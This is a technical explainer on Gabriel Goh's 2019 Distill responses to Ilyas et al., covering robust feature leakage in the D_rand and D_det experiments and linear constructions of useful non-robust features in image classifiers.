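# Robust feature leakage and linear examples of useful non-robust features: Gabriel Goh's 2019 responses to Ilyas et al.

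## The experiment that Goh responded to

Gabriel Goh, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote *Robust Feature Leakage* and *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, two short articles that the online machine-learning journal Distill published on 6 August 2019. They respond to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) paper from three months earlier on why image classifiers are so easy to fool. In the paper's best-known experiment, a classifier that learned only from images with seemingly wrong labels could recognise ordinary images fairly well, a result Goh called surprising.

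### Adversarial examples and the claim about features

An adversarial example is an input with a small perturbation deliberately chosen to make a classifier get it wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the perturbation that most increased a network's error, and found that a change people could hardly see was enough to cause a misclassification. The same perturbation could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data, which is hard to explain if adversarial examples are accidents of one particular network.

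Researchers first attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, or to overfitting. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that linear behaviour in high dimensions is enough to cause them. A linear model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every value by a tiny amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output rises by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of a weight. The total effect therefore grows with the number of values, and images have thousands of them. Goodfellow et al. used this method to change the prediction of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, by altering each value by no more than 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

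This explains how a small change can have a large effect on the output, but not why the model puts weight on such fragile directions. Ilyas and colleagues claim that classifiers are vulnerable because they rely on patterns that predict the class, on new images as well as on the training set, but can be flipped by a small perturbation. Training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use a faint texture that no person notices as readily as a tail or a pair of ears if it predicts the label equally well. An attacker can then reverse the texture without changing the ears. Two networks that learn from similar data will probably pick up similar textures, which would explain why perturbations carry over from one to the other.

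### Features, usefulness and robust usefulness

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for a problem with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A *feature* is any function f from inputs to real numbers, shifted and scaled so that, over the data, it has mean zero and variance one:

E[f(x)] = 0 and E[f(x)²] = 1.

Here E is the average over inputs and labels drawn from the data distribution. The definition allows many kinds of features. One might measure how furry an image looks, while another might be a weighted sum of pixels that nobody would think of computing. Features are scaled so that multiplying one by ten doesn't make it look ten times better.

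The *usefulness* of a feature is its correlation with the true label:

E[y·f(x)].

A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if this average is at least ρ. The average can't exceed 1 under the scaling above. If a feature f is negatively correlated with the label, then −f is also a feature and is useful.

*Robust usefulness* is the correlation that remains when an adversary perturbs each input to reduce it:

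E[ inf y·f(x + δ) ], with the infimum over all δ in Δ(x).

Δ(x) is the set of perturbations that the adversary may add to x, usually all those up to some fixed size. The infimum (in effect, the minimum) is taken inside the average, so the adversary picks the worst perturbation for each input separately, knowing its label. If the average is at least some γ > 0, the feature is γ-robustly useful, or simply a *robust feature*.

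A *useful non-robust feature* has a usefulness clearly above zero but a negative robust usefulness, so it fails the robust condition for every γ ≥ 0. Suppose a feature has a usefulness of 0.3. If the worst allowed perturbations lower y·f(x) by 0.1 on average, 0.2 remains and the feature is robust. If they lower it by 0.5, the result is −0.2, and the feature under attack points to the wrong class on average. The same feature can be robust or non-robust, depending on how large a perturbation the adversary may use.

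In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and predicts the class from the sign of the total. In a deep network, the features are the activations of the last layer before the output. Ordinary training adjusts the features and weights to make the predictions match the labels. Only a feature's usefulness matters for this, so a robust feature and a non-robust one with the same correlation with the label reduce the training loss equally. Robust training instead minimises the loss on the worst perturbed version of each input, so relying on a feature that an adversary can flip can increase this loss.

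### How Ilyas and colleagues built D_rand and D_det

If useful non-robust features exist, a classifier should be able to learn from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues could not simply delete the robust features from photographs, so they left those features in and broke their connection with the labels.

1. Train a standard classifier on the original training set. They used a ResNet-50, a common type of deep image network.
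2. For each training image x with label y, choose a target class t. For the dataset D_rand, draw t at random, with equal probability for every class. For D_det, take the next class in the list, t = y + 1, with the last class going back to the first.
3. Perturb x, within a fixed size ε, so that the standard classifier assigns it to t with as low a loss as possible.
4. Store the perturbed image with the label t, and throw the original label away.
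5. Train a new classifier on the stored images in the ordinary way.
6. Test the new classifier on ordinary, unperturbed test images with their true labels.

Step 3 uses projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual method for such attacks. Starting from the original image, PGD computes the direction that most quickly lowers the loss for class t, moves the image a short distance that way, and repeats. If a step takes the image further than ε from the original, PGD moves it back to distance ε. Ilyas and colleagues measured distance in the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, their smaller image dataset, they set ε to 0.5 and took 100 steps of length 0.1. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If these are scaled between 0 and 1, a perturbation of size 0.5 typically changes each number by about 0.009, or roughly two of the 256 brightness levels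 in an ordinary image file.

The images look unchanged to a person, so the labels look wrong. In D_det, every cat is labeled "deer" and every deer is labeled "dog". In D_rand, a cat can have any of the ten labels, and one time in ten it is labeled "cat".

Ilyas and colleagues want features that were useful but non-robust in the original data to correlate positively with the new label in both datasets. In D_rand, all other features should have a correlation of about zero with the new label. In D_det, the robust features should correlate negatively with it, because they still indicate the old class. They add that the procedure only approximates these conditions, since it acts on the features indirectly, through a trained model.

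### The results

CIFAR-10 is a standard test collection of small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes that range from airplanes to trucks. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images per class (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). A classifier that always gave the same answer would therefore score 10%. The second collection, Restricted ImageNet, groups some of the categories of the much larger ImageNet collection into nine broad classes such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". Perturbations to these images could have a size of up to 3.

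Accuracy on ordinary test images was as follows:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| D_rand | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| D_det | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 column is easier to interpret, because chance is 10% and both figures are far above it. The classes of Restricted ImageNet are very unequal. By the category ranges that Ilyas and colleagues list, dogs make up 118 of the 203 original ImageNet categories, so if the test set keeps those proportions, answering "dog" every time would score about 58%. Neither training set would train a classifier to do that, since D_rand spreads its labels evenly and D_det moves the dog pictures to another label. Still, the 64.4% accuracy on Restricted ImageNet is only about six points above that baseline.

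Other researchers have since repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, obtained 62.0% accuracy with D_rand and 33.4% with D_det. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built D_det with fewer steps and a larger L2 perturbation of 2.5, and obtained 33.2%. The D_rand result is almost the same as the original, while both D_det results are about ten points lower. The effect appears in every replication, but its size seems to depend more on the set-up with D_det than with D_rand.

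### Why the result counts as evidence

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, their reply to the Distill comments, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) set out the reasoning as a choice between two worlds. In "World 1", adversarial examples come from defects of the trained model. The classifier puts a large weight on some quantity unrelated to the class of a natural image, and the attacker nudges that quantity up or down. In "World 2", the attacker flips quantities that do help to classify natural images.

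In World 1, the new classifier would learn from the perturbed images to rely on the irrelevant quantity, which would not help on ordinary test images, whereas in World 2 it would learn something true about the classes. The accuracies are well above chance, so at least some of the perturbations must contain information that a classifier can use to recognize cats and trucks. The MIT group says explicitly that adversarial examples can also come from defects such as overfitting, but it denies that fixing those defects would eliminate adversarial examples.

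The claim that perturbations contain real information about the classes is separate from the claim that this information is *non-robust*, which D_rand and D_det support to different degrees. In D_rand the label is independent of the original picture, so the shape of a cat does not predict the label before the perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues concede that it might predict the label slightly afterwards, because PGD may also push the robust features a little towards the target class. They expected this correlation to be small and treated it as close to zero.

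D_det doesn't depend on that assumption. In that dataset, the shape of a cat strongly predicts the label "deer". A classifier that relied on shapes would label ordinary cats as deer and ordinary deer as dogs, and would score close to zero on the real test set. The new classifier scored 43.7% even though the robust features pulled it toward wrong answers. That pull is probably part of the reason the score is lower than the 63.3% for D_rand.

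### The Distill discussion

The paper drew intense interest on social media and in reading groups, and later appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. It also called for caution, because even careful researchers who study adversarial examples are prone to testing models with attacks that are weaker than they think. Distill therefore invited researchers to comment on the paper, and published their comments with replies from the original team. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, describe the format as an experiment the journal had wanted to try for several years. Chris Olah and Ludwig Schubert organised it. Some commenters were already working on the results when Distill found them, and others were specialists whom the editors approached. Several spent weeks on replications and new experiments.

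Goh wrote two of the six comments. In the others, Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new classifier learns nothing about ordinary images, and Eric Wallace showed that classifiers can also learn from other kinds of wrongly labelled data. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer argued for a broader idea of robustness than resistance to tiny perturbations, and Reiichiro Nakano tested robust networks on style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another.

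Goh and Nakkiran were both sceptical of the experiment on mislabelled images at first, but each wrote their own implementation and found that it worked. Nakkiran reproduced D_det for L2 attacks and for attacks that limit the largest change to any single pixel value. Goh reproduced D_det and D_rand for L2 attacks. No commenter reported a failed replication.

Goh accepts the accuracies as real in both comments and asks how to interpret them. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, he asks whether robust features could explain them, since the new classifier might be picking up faint robust cues that PGD had left in the images. He estimates how much accuracy such cues can provide by training a linear classifier on robust features only. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, he asks what a useful non-robust feature would look like and builds two kinds by hand in linear models.

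## Measuring how much robust features could explain

If PGD also pushes robust features slightly towards the target class, they end up weakly correlated with the random labels in D_rand. Goh calls this *robust feature leakage*.

In Nakkiran's example, an attack that turns a dog into a "plane" may also make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against a blue background. The overall blueness of a picture is hard to change. Even if an attacker used the whole L2 limit of 0.5 to raise the 1,024 blue values of a CIFAR-10 image equally, each would rise by only about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, far less than the difference between photographs of skies and living rooms. But if thousands of pictures labelled "plane" are all a little bluer than the rest, a new classifier can learn that blue suggests a plane. Blue also suggests a plane in ordinary photographs, so the classifier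 would recognise some real planes without using any non-robust feature.

### The cat-and-dog example

In their reply to Goh, Engstrom and colleagues explain leakage with a single feature f, which is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and a perturbation size of 0.1. They state the result as an inequality, but it is easy to work out in numbers. Suppose the attack can move f by 0.1 towards the new label, and write y = +1 for the label "cat" and y = −1 for "dog":

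| Picture | New label | f after the attack | y·f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | Cat (+1) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Cat | Dog (−1) | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Dog | Dog (−1) | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| Dog | Cat (+1) | −0.9 | −0.9 |

With random labels, as in D_rand, all four cases are equally common. Before the attack, y·f is +1 in half of them and −1 in the other half, so the correlation between the feature and the new label is zero. After the attack, it is (1.1 − 0.9)/2 = +0.1. D_det labels every cat "dog" and every dog "cat", which leaves only the two cases with −0.9. The attack weakens the correlation from −1 to −0.9, which is still strongly misleading.

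A correlation of 0.1 in training can produce 100% accuracy in the test. Suppose a linear classifier has f as its only feature. Trained on D_rand, it learns a small positive weight for f. It gets only about half of its training labels right, because f still mostly reflects the real animal. On ordinary photographs, however, with any positive weight it classifies every cat and every dog correctly. If it is trained on D_det instead, the weight is negative and it classifies every ordinary photograph incorrectly.

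The leaked correlation therefore only needs to be large enough for the learner to distinguish it from noise. In a training set of 50,000 images, a correlation that arises by chance is typically around 0.004. Real images have many overlapping features, and no single feature separates the classes perfectly, so we can't use the example to estimate how much accuracy leakage provides on CIFAR-10.

### Ten features that are certain to be robust

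To measure leakage, Goh needed features that he could prove were robust. He took them from a robust linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Such a classifier computes one score per class,

f_i(x) = w_i·x,

where w_i holds the 3,072 weights for class i. The ten scores are Goh's ten features, and each is robustly useful for recognising its own class.

Ilyas and colleagues define robustness only for two classes, so Goh proposes two ways to extend the definition to ten. His features satisfy both:

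- **Correlation:** for at least one class, the feature is γ-robustly useful with γ = 0 when the adversary can move each image by an L2 distance of up to 0.25. In other words, its correlation with that class may shrink under attack but does not become negative.
- **Stability:** the feature comes from a robust model whose predictions stay the same within an L2 distance of 0.25 for at least 80% of the test images.

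The correlation condition is weak, since it allows a feature whose usefulness falls to zero under attack. The stability condition doesn't require correct predictions, so a model that classified every image as a frog would pass. The two conditions are more convincing together, because a feature must both be useful for some class and come from a stable model.

Goh chose linear features because he could check both conditions exactly. With a deep network, a researcher usually attacks a feature and sees how far it falls, and a better attack might make it fall further. But a perturbation can lower a linear feature by at most the perturbation's size times the length of the weight vector, whatever the image. The gap between two class scores is also a linear function of the image, so the same calculation shows whether any perturbation of size 0.25 could change the model's prediction.

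Goh then trained one new linear classifier on D_rand and another on D_det, using only these ten features as input. If either classifier does better than chance on ordinary test images, a robust signal must have leaked into its training data.

The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set with D_rand and 6.81% with D_det. Random guessing on the 10,000 test images would get 10%, give or take 0.3 percentage points, so neither difference from chance is an accident of the test sample.

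Goh concludes that robust features can account for a "non-trivial portion" of the D_rand accuracy, and advises interpreting the D_rand result with caution. He describes 23.5% as a weak lower bound. For D_det he finds no evidence of leakage and calls the result "negative leakage". He considers it plausible that non-robust features account for most of the D_det accuracy, as Ilyas and colleagues claim.

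The score is below chance, as the cat-and-dog example predicts, although with ten classes it need not fall to zero. A classifier that has learned to call cats "deer" and deer "dogs" labels an ordinary deer correctly only when it mistakes the deer for a cat. If it recognises the original class 39% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other nine, it will be right on (100 − 39)/9 = 6.8% of ordinary images. Linear classifiers on raw CIFAR-10 pixels usually score around 40%, so 6.81% is about what one would expect if Goh's classifier had learned only the shifted labels.

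### What the 23.5% establishes

Goh's result undermines a common argument about D_rand. In a Reddit thread that Andrew Ilyas started in May 2019, a reader attributed all of the 63.3% accuracy to non-robust features, arguing that robust features were uncorrelated with the random label. That reasoning fails if ten robust features alone can more than double the accuracy of guessing.

Goh's result doesn't show how much the network in the original experiment relied on the leaked signal, if at all. Goh gave his classifier only robust features, but the deep network that Ilyas and colleagues trained could use anything in the images, and the perturbations probably strengthened non-robust features much more than robust ones.

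Accuracies from different sets of features don't add up, because both sets may identify the same images correctly. The 39.8-point gap between 23.5% and 63.3% therefore doesn't measure how much non-robust features contribute. Non-robust features alone might still produce 63.3% accuracy with all leakage removed.

The 23.5% figure may also understate the available signal, because ten linear features describe an image only crudely. Linear classifiers typically reach only 40% on CIFAR-10 even with correct labels, and 23.5% is nearly half of that gain over chance. The most informative comparison would be with the accuracy of Goh's ten features with the original labels, which he does not report.

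Goh notes that nonlinear features, such as those from a robust deep network, might raise the bound. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) later took up the problem of bounding leakage in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, a study of perturbations that each work on many images.

An earlier experiment by Ilyas and colleagues gives some idea of how much a deep network can learn from leakage. They rebuilt both datasets with perturbations computed against a robust classifier instead of a standard one. They expected these perturbations to contain little predictive non-robust signal, so any accuracy on ordinary images that a new classifier gains from them is probably mostly due to leakage. New classifiers reached 25.2% accuracy when trained on this version of D_rand and 5.8% on this version of D_det. Both figures are close to Goh's, although these classifiers were not restricted to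 linear features.

This makes it less likely that leakage explains most of the 63.3%, but it isn't an upper bound on how much leakage contributes. Perturbations aimed at a robust classifier may leak a different signal from those aimed at a standard one. Test accuracy also fell during training, and 25.2% is the final value.

### The difference in perturbation size

Goh certified his features at a radius of 0.25, whereas Ilyas and colleagues built the CIFAR-10 datasets with perturbations of up to 0.5. Doubling the radius doubles the usefulness a linear feature loses. A feature with a usefulness of 0.3 that loses 0.2 at radius 0.25 keeps 0.1 and counts as robust. At 0.5, the same feature loses 0.4, ends at −0.1 and counts as non-robust. If some of Goh's ten features are like this, part of the 23.5% comes from features that are non-robust at the radius used in the original experiment, and Ilyas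 and colleagues could count that part as evidence for their claim.

The choice of radius is partly arbitrary. In the Reddit thread, andrew_ilyas pointed out that the performance of robust classifiers depends heavily on the radius, and that one figure in the paper used 0.25 while the experiment with shifted labels used 0.5. He added that one can easily choose a larger radius at which perturbations are still invisible to people but robust classifiers are much less robust.

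Goh's D_det result suggests that the mismatch matters little here. He used the same ten features for both datasets. If the perturbations in D_det had reversed those features, the features would have indicated the new class, and the classifier trained on them would have scored above chance on ordinary images. It scored 6.81%, so overall the features still indicated the old class after the attack.

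This is weaker than a certificate at 0.5, because those perturbations were computed with PGD against a deep network, and an attack aimed directly at the ten features could do more damage. But the perturbations that matter for leakage are the ones actually in the data. Goh does not state the radius he used for the datasets, but he refers to them as defined in the MIT paper, which implies 0.5.

### The 88% baseline

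Goh presents his results as "23.5% (out of 88%)" for D_rand and "6.81% (out of 44%)" for D_det. The 44% matches the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues report for D_det on CIFAR-10. But the 88% matches their 87.9% for D_rand on Restricted ImageNet, a dataset Goh's experiment didn't use. Their CIFAR-10 figure for D_rand is 63.3%.

The choice of baseline changes the apparent size of the leakage considerably:

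| Baseline for D_rand | 23.5% as a share of the baseline | Share after subtracting 10% for chance from both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 63.3% (CIFAR-10) | 37% | 25% |
| 88% (Goh's figure) | 27% | 17% |

Goh may have copied a number from the wrong column of the results table, where the two figures are side by side. This is the simplest explanation, and it would also account for his D_det baseline being correct. The figure is unlikely to have changed between versions of the paper, because the reader in the Reddit thread was already quoting 63.3% in May 2019.

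The 88% may instead come from Goh's own replication, where different settings might have produced a higher figure. Engstrom and colleagues confirm in their Distill overview that he reproduced both datasets for L2 attacks, but they give no accuracies.

The MIT paper also reports a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 87.68%, which rounds to 88%, for a classifier trained on a separate "non-robust dataset" that is neither D_rand nor D_det. Ilyas and colleagues made that dataset by altering each image until its activations in a standard network's second-to-last layer matched those for another image.

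Neither Goh's article nor the MIT group's reply explains where the 88% comes from. For CIFAR-10 the appropriate baseline is 63.3%, which makes leakage look more important than it does in Goh's comparison. Even with that baseline, the percentages in the table compare a linear classifier with a deep network, and are not shares of what the deep network learned.

### The reply from the MIT group

Engstrom and colleagues call leakage a valid concern and say it was one of their main reasons for creating D_det. They agree that robust features in D_rand can have a small positive correlation with the new label. They write that small perturbations can encode robust features in a dataset that starts with no useful features. They describe Goh's experiment as a clever way to show that leakage is possible.

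They maintain that D_rand still supports two conclusions: PGD alters real features of the data, and a model can learn from images whose labels look meaningless to people. Both hold despite leakage, because a faint blue tint that helps to identify planes is a real feature, and a dog labelled "plane" still looks wrong. But D_rand alone can't establish that the features a model learns from it are non-robust.

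Ilyas et al. base that conclusion on D_det, where a small perturbation can't make the robust features point to the new class. They therefore argue that leakage doesn't affect their main thesis, which is that attackers can exploit features that help to classify ordinary images. They add that D_det shows that non-robust features are enough for generalisation, and they cite a further test with relabelled images as evidence that a model may even rely on these features more than on robust ones.

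The MIT researchers make a related argument in their answer to Nakkiran. If PGD had added only a weak leaked signal to D_det, they would expect the new classifier to rely on the much stronger robust features and mostly predict the shifted labels. But it did better on the true labels.

This argument supports D_det more strongly than Goh's failure to find leakage there does. A linear classifier with ten inputs is a weak detector because it can easily miss a signal, although any signal it finds is real. The argument doesn't depend on the detector, because it is based on how D_det was built. Any robust signal that leaks towards the new class has to compete with a far stronger one that points to the old class, as in the cat-and-dog example, where the attack adds 0.1 to a correlation of −1.

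Ilyas and colleagues also changed their paper. In an earlier version, they described the robust features in D_rand as uncorrelated with the new label and set the correlation equal to zero. In the NeurIPS version, they write that these features "can be only slightly correlated" with the label after the perturbation, and set the correlation to approximately zero. In a footnote, they credit Goh with a way to quantify robust feature leakage and report that leakage on D_rand can provide a "(small)" amount of test accuracy.

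The Distill overview similarly describes the contribution as "a little bit", while Goh calls it non-trivial. "Small" is difficult to justify from his experiment alone, because the 13.5 points above chance he found with ten linear features are only a lower bound on the total.

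## Building useful non-robust features in linear models

The results with D_rand and D_det suggest that useful non-robust features exist, but they don't show what one looks like. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh looks for them in linear models, where a short formula gives the robust usefulness of any feature exactly.

### The decomposition

A linear feature multiplies the input x by a vector of weights a and rescales the result:

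f(x) = a·x / ||a||_Σ, where ||a||_Σ = √(aᵀΣa) and Σ = E[xxᵀ].

Goh assumes that the inputs have mean zero. The data norm ||a||_Σ is then the standard deviation of a·x over the dataset, so dividing by it gives f a variance of one, as the definition of a feature requires. The derivation takes four steps:

1. Since f is linear, f(x + δ) = f(x) + f(δ). Robust usefulness is therefore E[y·f(x) + inf y·f(δ)], with the infimum over all perturbations δ of size at most ε.
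2. Writing out f(δ) turns the second term into inf y·(a·δ) / ||a||_Σ.
3. The label y is +1 or −1, so it can only change the sign of a·δ. If the adversary may use δ, it may also use −δ, so the infimum is the same for both labels and y drops out. What remains doesn't depend on the input, and it moves outside the average.
4. The lowest value that a·δ can take is −ε||a||_*. The dual norm ||a||_* is the highest value of a·δ over all δ of size 1.

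The result is

E[inf y·f(x + δ)] = E[y·f(x)] − ε·||a||_* / ||a||_Σ.

Robust usefulness is usefulness minus a penalty. The penalty does not depend on the labels, only on the weights, the adversary, and how much the data vary along *a*.

The dual norm depends on which norm limits the perturbation. Under an L2 limit, it is the ordinary length of a, and the worst perturbation is parallel to a. Under a limit on the largest change to any pixel, it is the sum of the absolute weights, and ε||a||_* is the εmn of Goodfellow and colleagues. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that this quantity means little by itself because a·x also grows with the number of pixels. When they enlarged handwritten digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, a linear classifier became no easier to fool with faint changes. In the decomposition, their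 objection corresponds to dividing ε||a||_* by ||a||_Σ.

With two equally common classes, E[y·(a·x)] is half the distance between the class averages along a. If a has length 1 and the attack is L2, the feature's robust usefulness is therefore (half that distance − ε) / ||a||_Σ, so the feature is robust exactly when half that distance exceeds ε.

### Trucks and frogs

Goh applied the formula to the truck and frog images in CIFAR-10. He used the singular vectors of the data as features. These are perpendicular directions of length 1 in pixel space, ordered by how much the images vary along them. In photographs, the first few are usually broad patterns of light and dark, and the later ones are fine, high-frequency patterns.

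For a singular vector under an L2 attack, ||a||_* is 1 and ||a||_Σ is the singular value λ (scaled for the number of images), so the penalty is ε/λ. Usefulness can't exceed 1, so every direction with λ below ε is non-robust, however well it predicts the label. Most directions in CIFAR-10 fall below this threshold at ε = 0.5, the perturbation size that Ilyas and colleagues used. Pixel values have a standard deviation of roughly 0.25, which gives a total variance of about 192 over 3,072 directions, so at most about a quarter of the directions can have a standard deviation above 0.5.

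Goh plots the logarithm of each vector's usefulness against the logarithm of λ. High-frequency directions are both less useful and less robust, and Goh describes useful non-robust features as "conspicuously absent". But a classifier can use any weighted sum of these directions, and he finds two ways to build a useful non-robust feature from such a sum.

### The ensemble feature

The first construction adds up many weak features. Goh takes the idea from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which describes a problem with one robust feature that matches the label y 95% of the time and d other features that barely predict it. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance one. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign about 51% of the time, but their average has the right sign 99.9% of the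 time. An adversary who can shift every weak feature by 2η = 0.06 can move the mean from ηy to −ηy, so the average has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid this trade-off in their problem. A classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has accuracy of at most 19δ under attack, so one that is ordinarily 99% accurate is at most 19% accurate under attack. More training data wouldn't help, because the weak features do predict the label.

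Goh's version discards every singular vector above a certain robustness, flips the signs of the rest where needed so that each correlates positively with the label, and adds them up. Singular vectors are uncorrelated over the data, so their noise largely cancels.

Take 100 uncorrelated directions, each with a correlation of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and let ε be 0.1. One direction alone has a robust usefulness of 0.05 − 0.1/0.05 = −1.95. For the sum of all 100:

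- The average of y·(a·x) is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25.
- The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.05²) = 0.5, so the usefulness is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.
- The weight vector has length √100 = 10, so the penalty is 0.1 × 10/0.5 = 2.
- The robust usefulness is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5.

Adding the directions multiplies the usefulness by ten and leaves the penalty at 2. Goh considers this construction the closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

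Chance correlations can inflate the measured usefulness of such a feature on real images. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 training images of trucks and frogs, so a direction with no relation to the label will still show a chance correlation of around 0.01. Choosing the signs to make these correlations positive and then measuring the sum on the same images adds up the noise along with any real signal. For 2,500 pure-noise directions of equal variance, the apparent usefulness would be about 0.4. Goh reports an empirical correlation and doesn't mention separate test images, so part of his ensemble's usefulness may be due to chance.

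### The contaminated feature

The second construction needs only two directions, a robust one that predicts the label and a non-robust one that doesn't. Goh mixes them as (1 − α)·a_non-robust + α·a_robust and rescales the result.

Let x1 have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with the label. Let x2 have a standard deviation of 0.01 and no correlation with either the label or x1. With ε = 0.1, x1 alone has a robust usefulness of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. For the mixture 0.01·x1 + x2:

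- The average of y·(a·x) is 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006.
- The standard deviation is √(0.01² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.0141, so the usefulness is about 0.42.
- The weight vector has length about 1, so the penalty is 0.1/0.0141 ≈ 7.07.
- The robust usefulness is about −6.6.

The worst perturbation shifts x2 by 0.1, which is ten of its standard deviations, and x1 by only 0.001. All the information about the class is in x1, which the attack barely changes. The mixture still meets Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful non-robust feature, as does the ensemble.

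Goh calls this a flaw in using robust usefulness to define such features, because a feature can meet the definition when its non-robustness comes from contamination "rather than something more fundamental". In the terms of Engstrom and colleagues, the ensemble belongs to World 2, and the mixture belongs to World 1 because it puts weight on an irrelevant quantity.

The flaw also makes useful non-robust features too easy to find. Any dataset with one useful robust direction and one useless direction of very low variance contains them, so their existence under the formal definition does little to explain why real classifiers fail.

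### Boundary tilting

Three years before Goh's article, Tanay and Griffin proposed a similar mechanism to explain adversarial examples. Goh doesn't cite them, but his contaminated feature is essentially a tilted boundary in their sense.

They start from the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. Its weight vector points from one class average to the other. They measure the strength of a linear classifier's adversarial examples by the angle between its weight vector and the centroid classifier's. Tilting the boundary towards a direction along which the data hardly vary increases this angle but changes few predictions. In their example, the variance is 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other, and tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes only 0.2% of predictions.

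In the two-dimensional example above, the nearest centroid classifier uses only x1, and adding x2 tilts it. The mixture 0.01·x1 + x2 is tilted so far that it is much less useful than x1 alone. The milder mixture 0.1·x1 + x2 has a usefulness of 0.597, almost the same as x1 alone, and a robust usefulness of −0.40.

Putting weight on x2 only lowers a classifier's accuracy, so it is less obvious why a trained classifier would do it. Tanay and Griffin attribute this to overfitting. In their experiments with support vector machines, a standard type of linear classifier, weak regularisation produced strongly tilted boundaries. Ilyas and colleagues reply in an appendix that the perturbations in their datasets carry information that generalises, which overfitting alone wouldn't explain.

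Contamination can also arise because training data are scarce. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, study a linear model with one informative direction of variance γ and d uninformative directions of variance 1. A predictor built from a single training example includes that example's uninformative part. By their formulas, with γ = 1,000 and d = 50,000, the best such predictor still captures enough of the informative direction to reach a test error of 0.05, compared with 1 for always answering zero. But the uninformative directions make its weight vector about seven times as long as the ideal predictor's, so an L2 adversary can move its output about seven times as far.

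### The reply and what D_det rules out

Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition allows contaminated features, but argue that their experiment rules them out. In D_det, an attack on a contaminated feature would flip only the useless part. The robust part would still indicate the old class, so a classifier trained on D_det would fail on ordinary images, but the classifiers in the experiment succeed.

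The two examples confirm this. Suppose there are two classes, with normally distributed values within each, and D_det swaps the labels. In the contaminated case, the attack moves x2 by 0.1 towards the new label. This raises x2's correlation with that label from zero to 0.995, while x1's correlation is about −0.6. The best linear classifier for these data relies almost entirely on x2, which is only noise on ordinary images, and gives x1 a small negative weight. In the ensemble, the attack moves each of the 100 directions by 0.01, which changes the average, measured towards the new label, from −0.0025 to +0.0075. A new classifier learns a positive weight for every direction, which is also correct for ordinary images.

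| Feature | Usefulness | Robust usefulness | Accuracy on ordinary images after training on D_det |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble | 0.5 | −1.5 | 72% |
| Contaminated | 0.42 | −6.6 | 48% |

Chance accuracy is 50% here, so the experiment distinguishes between two features that the definition treats alike, which Goh calls surprising. The real D_det classifier did far better than chance on CIFAR-10, so contamination of this kind can't be the whole explanation.

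A network could use both kinds of feature at once, and the ensembles alone could lift its D_det accuracy above chance. The other kind may therefore still contribute to the network's vulnerability, but the accuracy can't be used to estimate how much comes from each.

The reply also implicitly assumes that the useless part is uncorrelated with the robust part. Suppose instead that x1 = 0.6y + 0.8n, where n is noise with variance 1, and x2 = 0.01n. Each has the same standard deviation and correlation with the label as before, and x2 is still useless by the definition. But x1 − 80·x2 equals 0.6y, which identifies the class perfectly, because x2 cancels the noise in x1. Statisticians call a variable like x2 a suppressor. The combination has a usefulness of 1 and a robust usefulness of about −12.3.

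This feature passes the D_det test. After the attack, x1 − 80·x2 equals about 7.4 times the new label, and the noise still cancels. A linear classifier fitted to these data by least squares would learn this combination and classify every ordinary image correctly. D_det therefore rules out contamination by a direction that adds nothing to the robust feature, but it doesn't rule out every mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless non-robust one. The Gaussian model in Ilyas et al. allows such mixtures because its best classifier can put weight on directions in which the class averages don't differ.

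In a remark added to the revised paper, Ilyas and colleagues credit Goh and concede that their framework doesn't necessarily capture non-robust features "exactly as we intuitively might think of them", and that such features can arise as combinations of useful robust and useless non-robust ones. They write that their experiments preclude these constructions and so support a stronger statement than their definitions can express, but the suppressor example shows that "preclude" is too strong.

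### The search for a better definition

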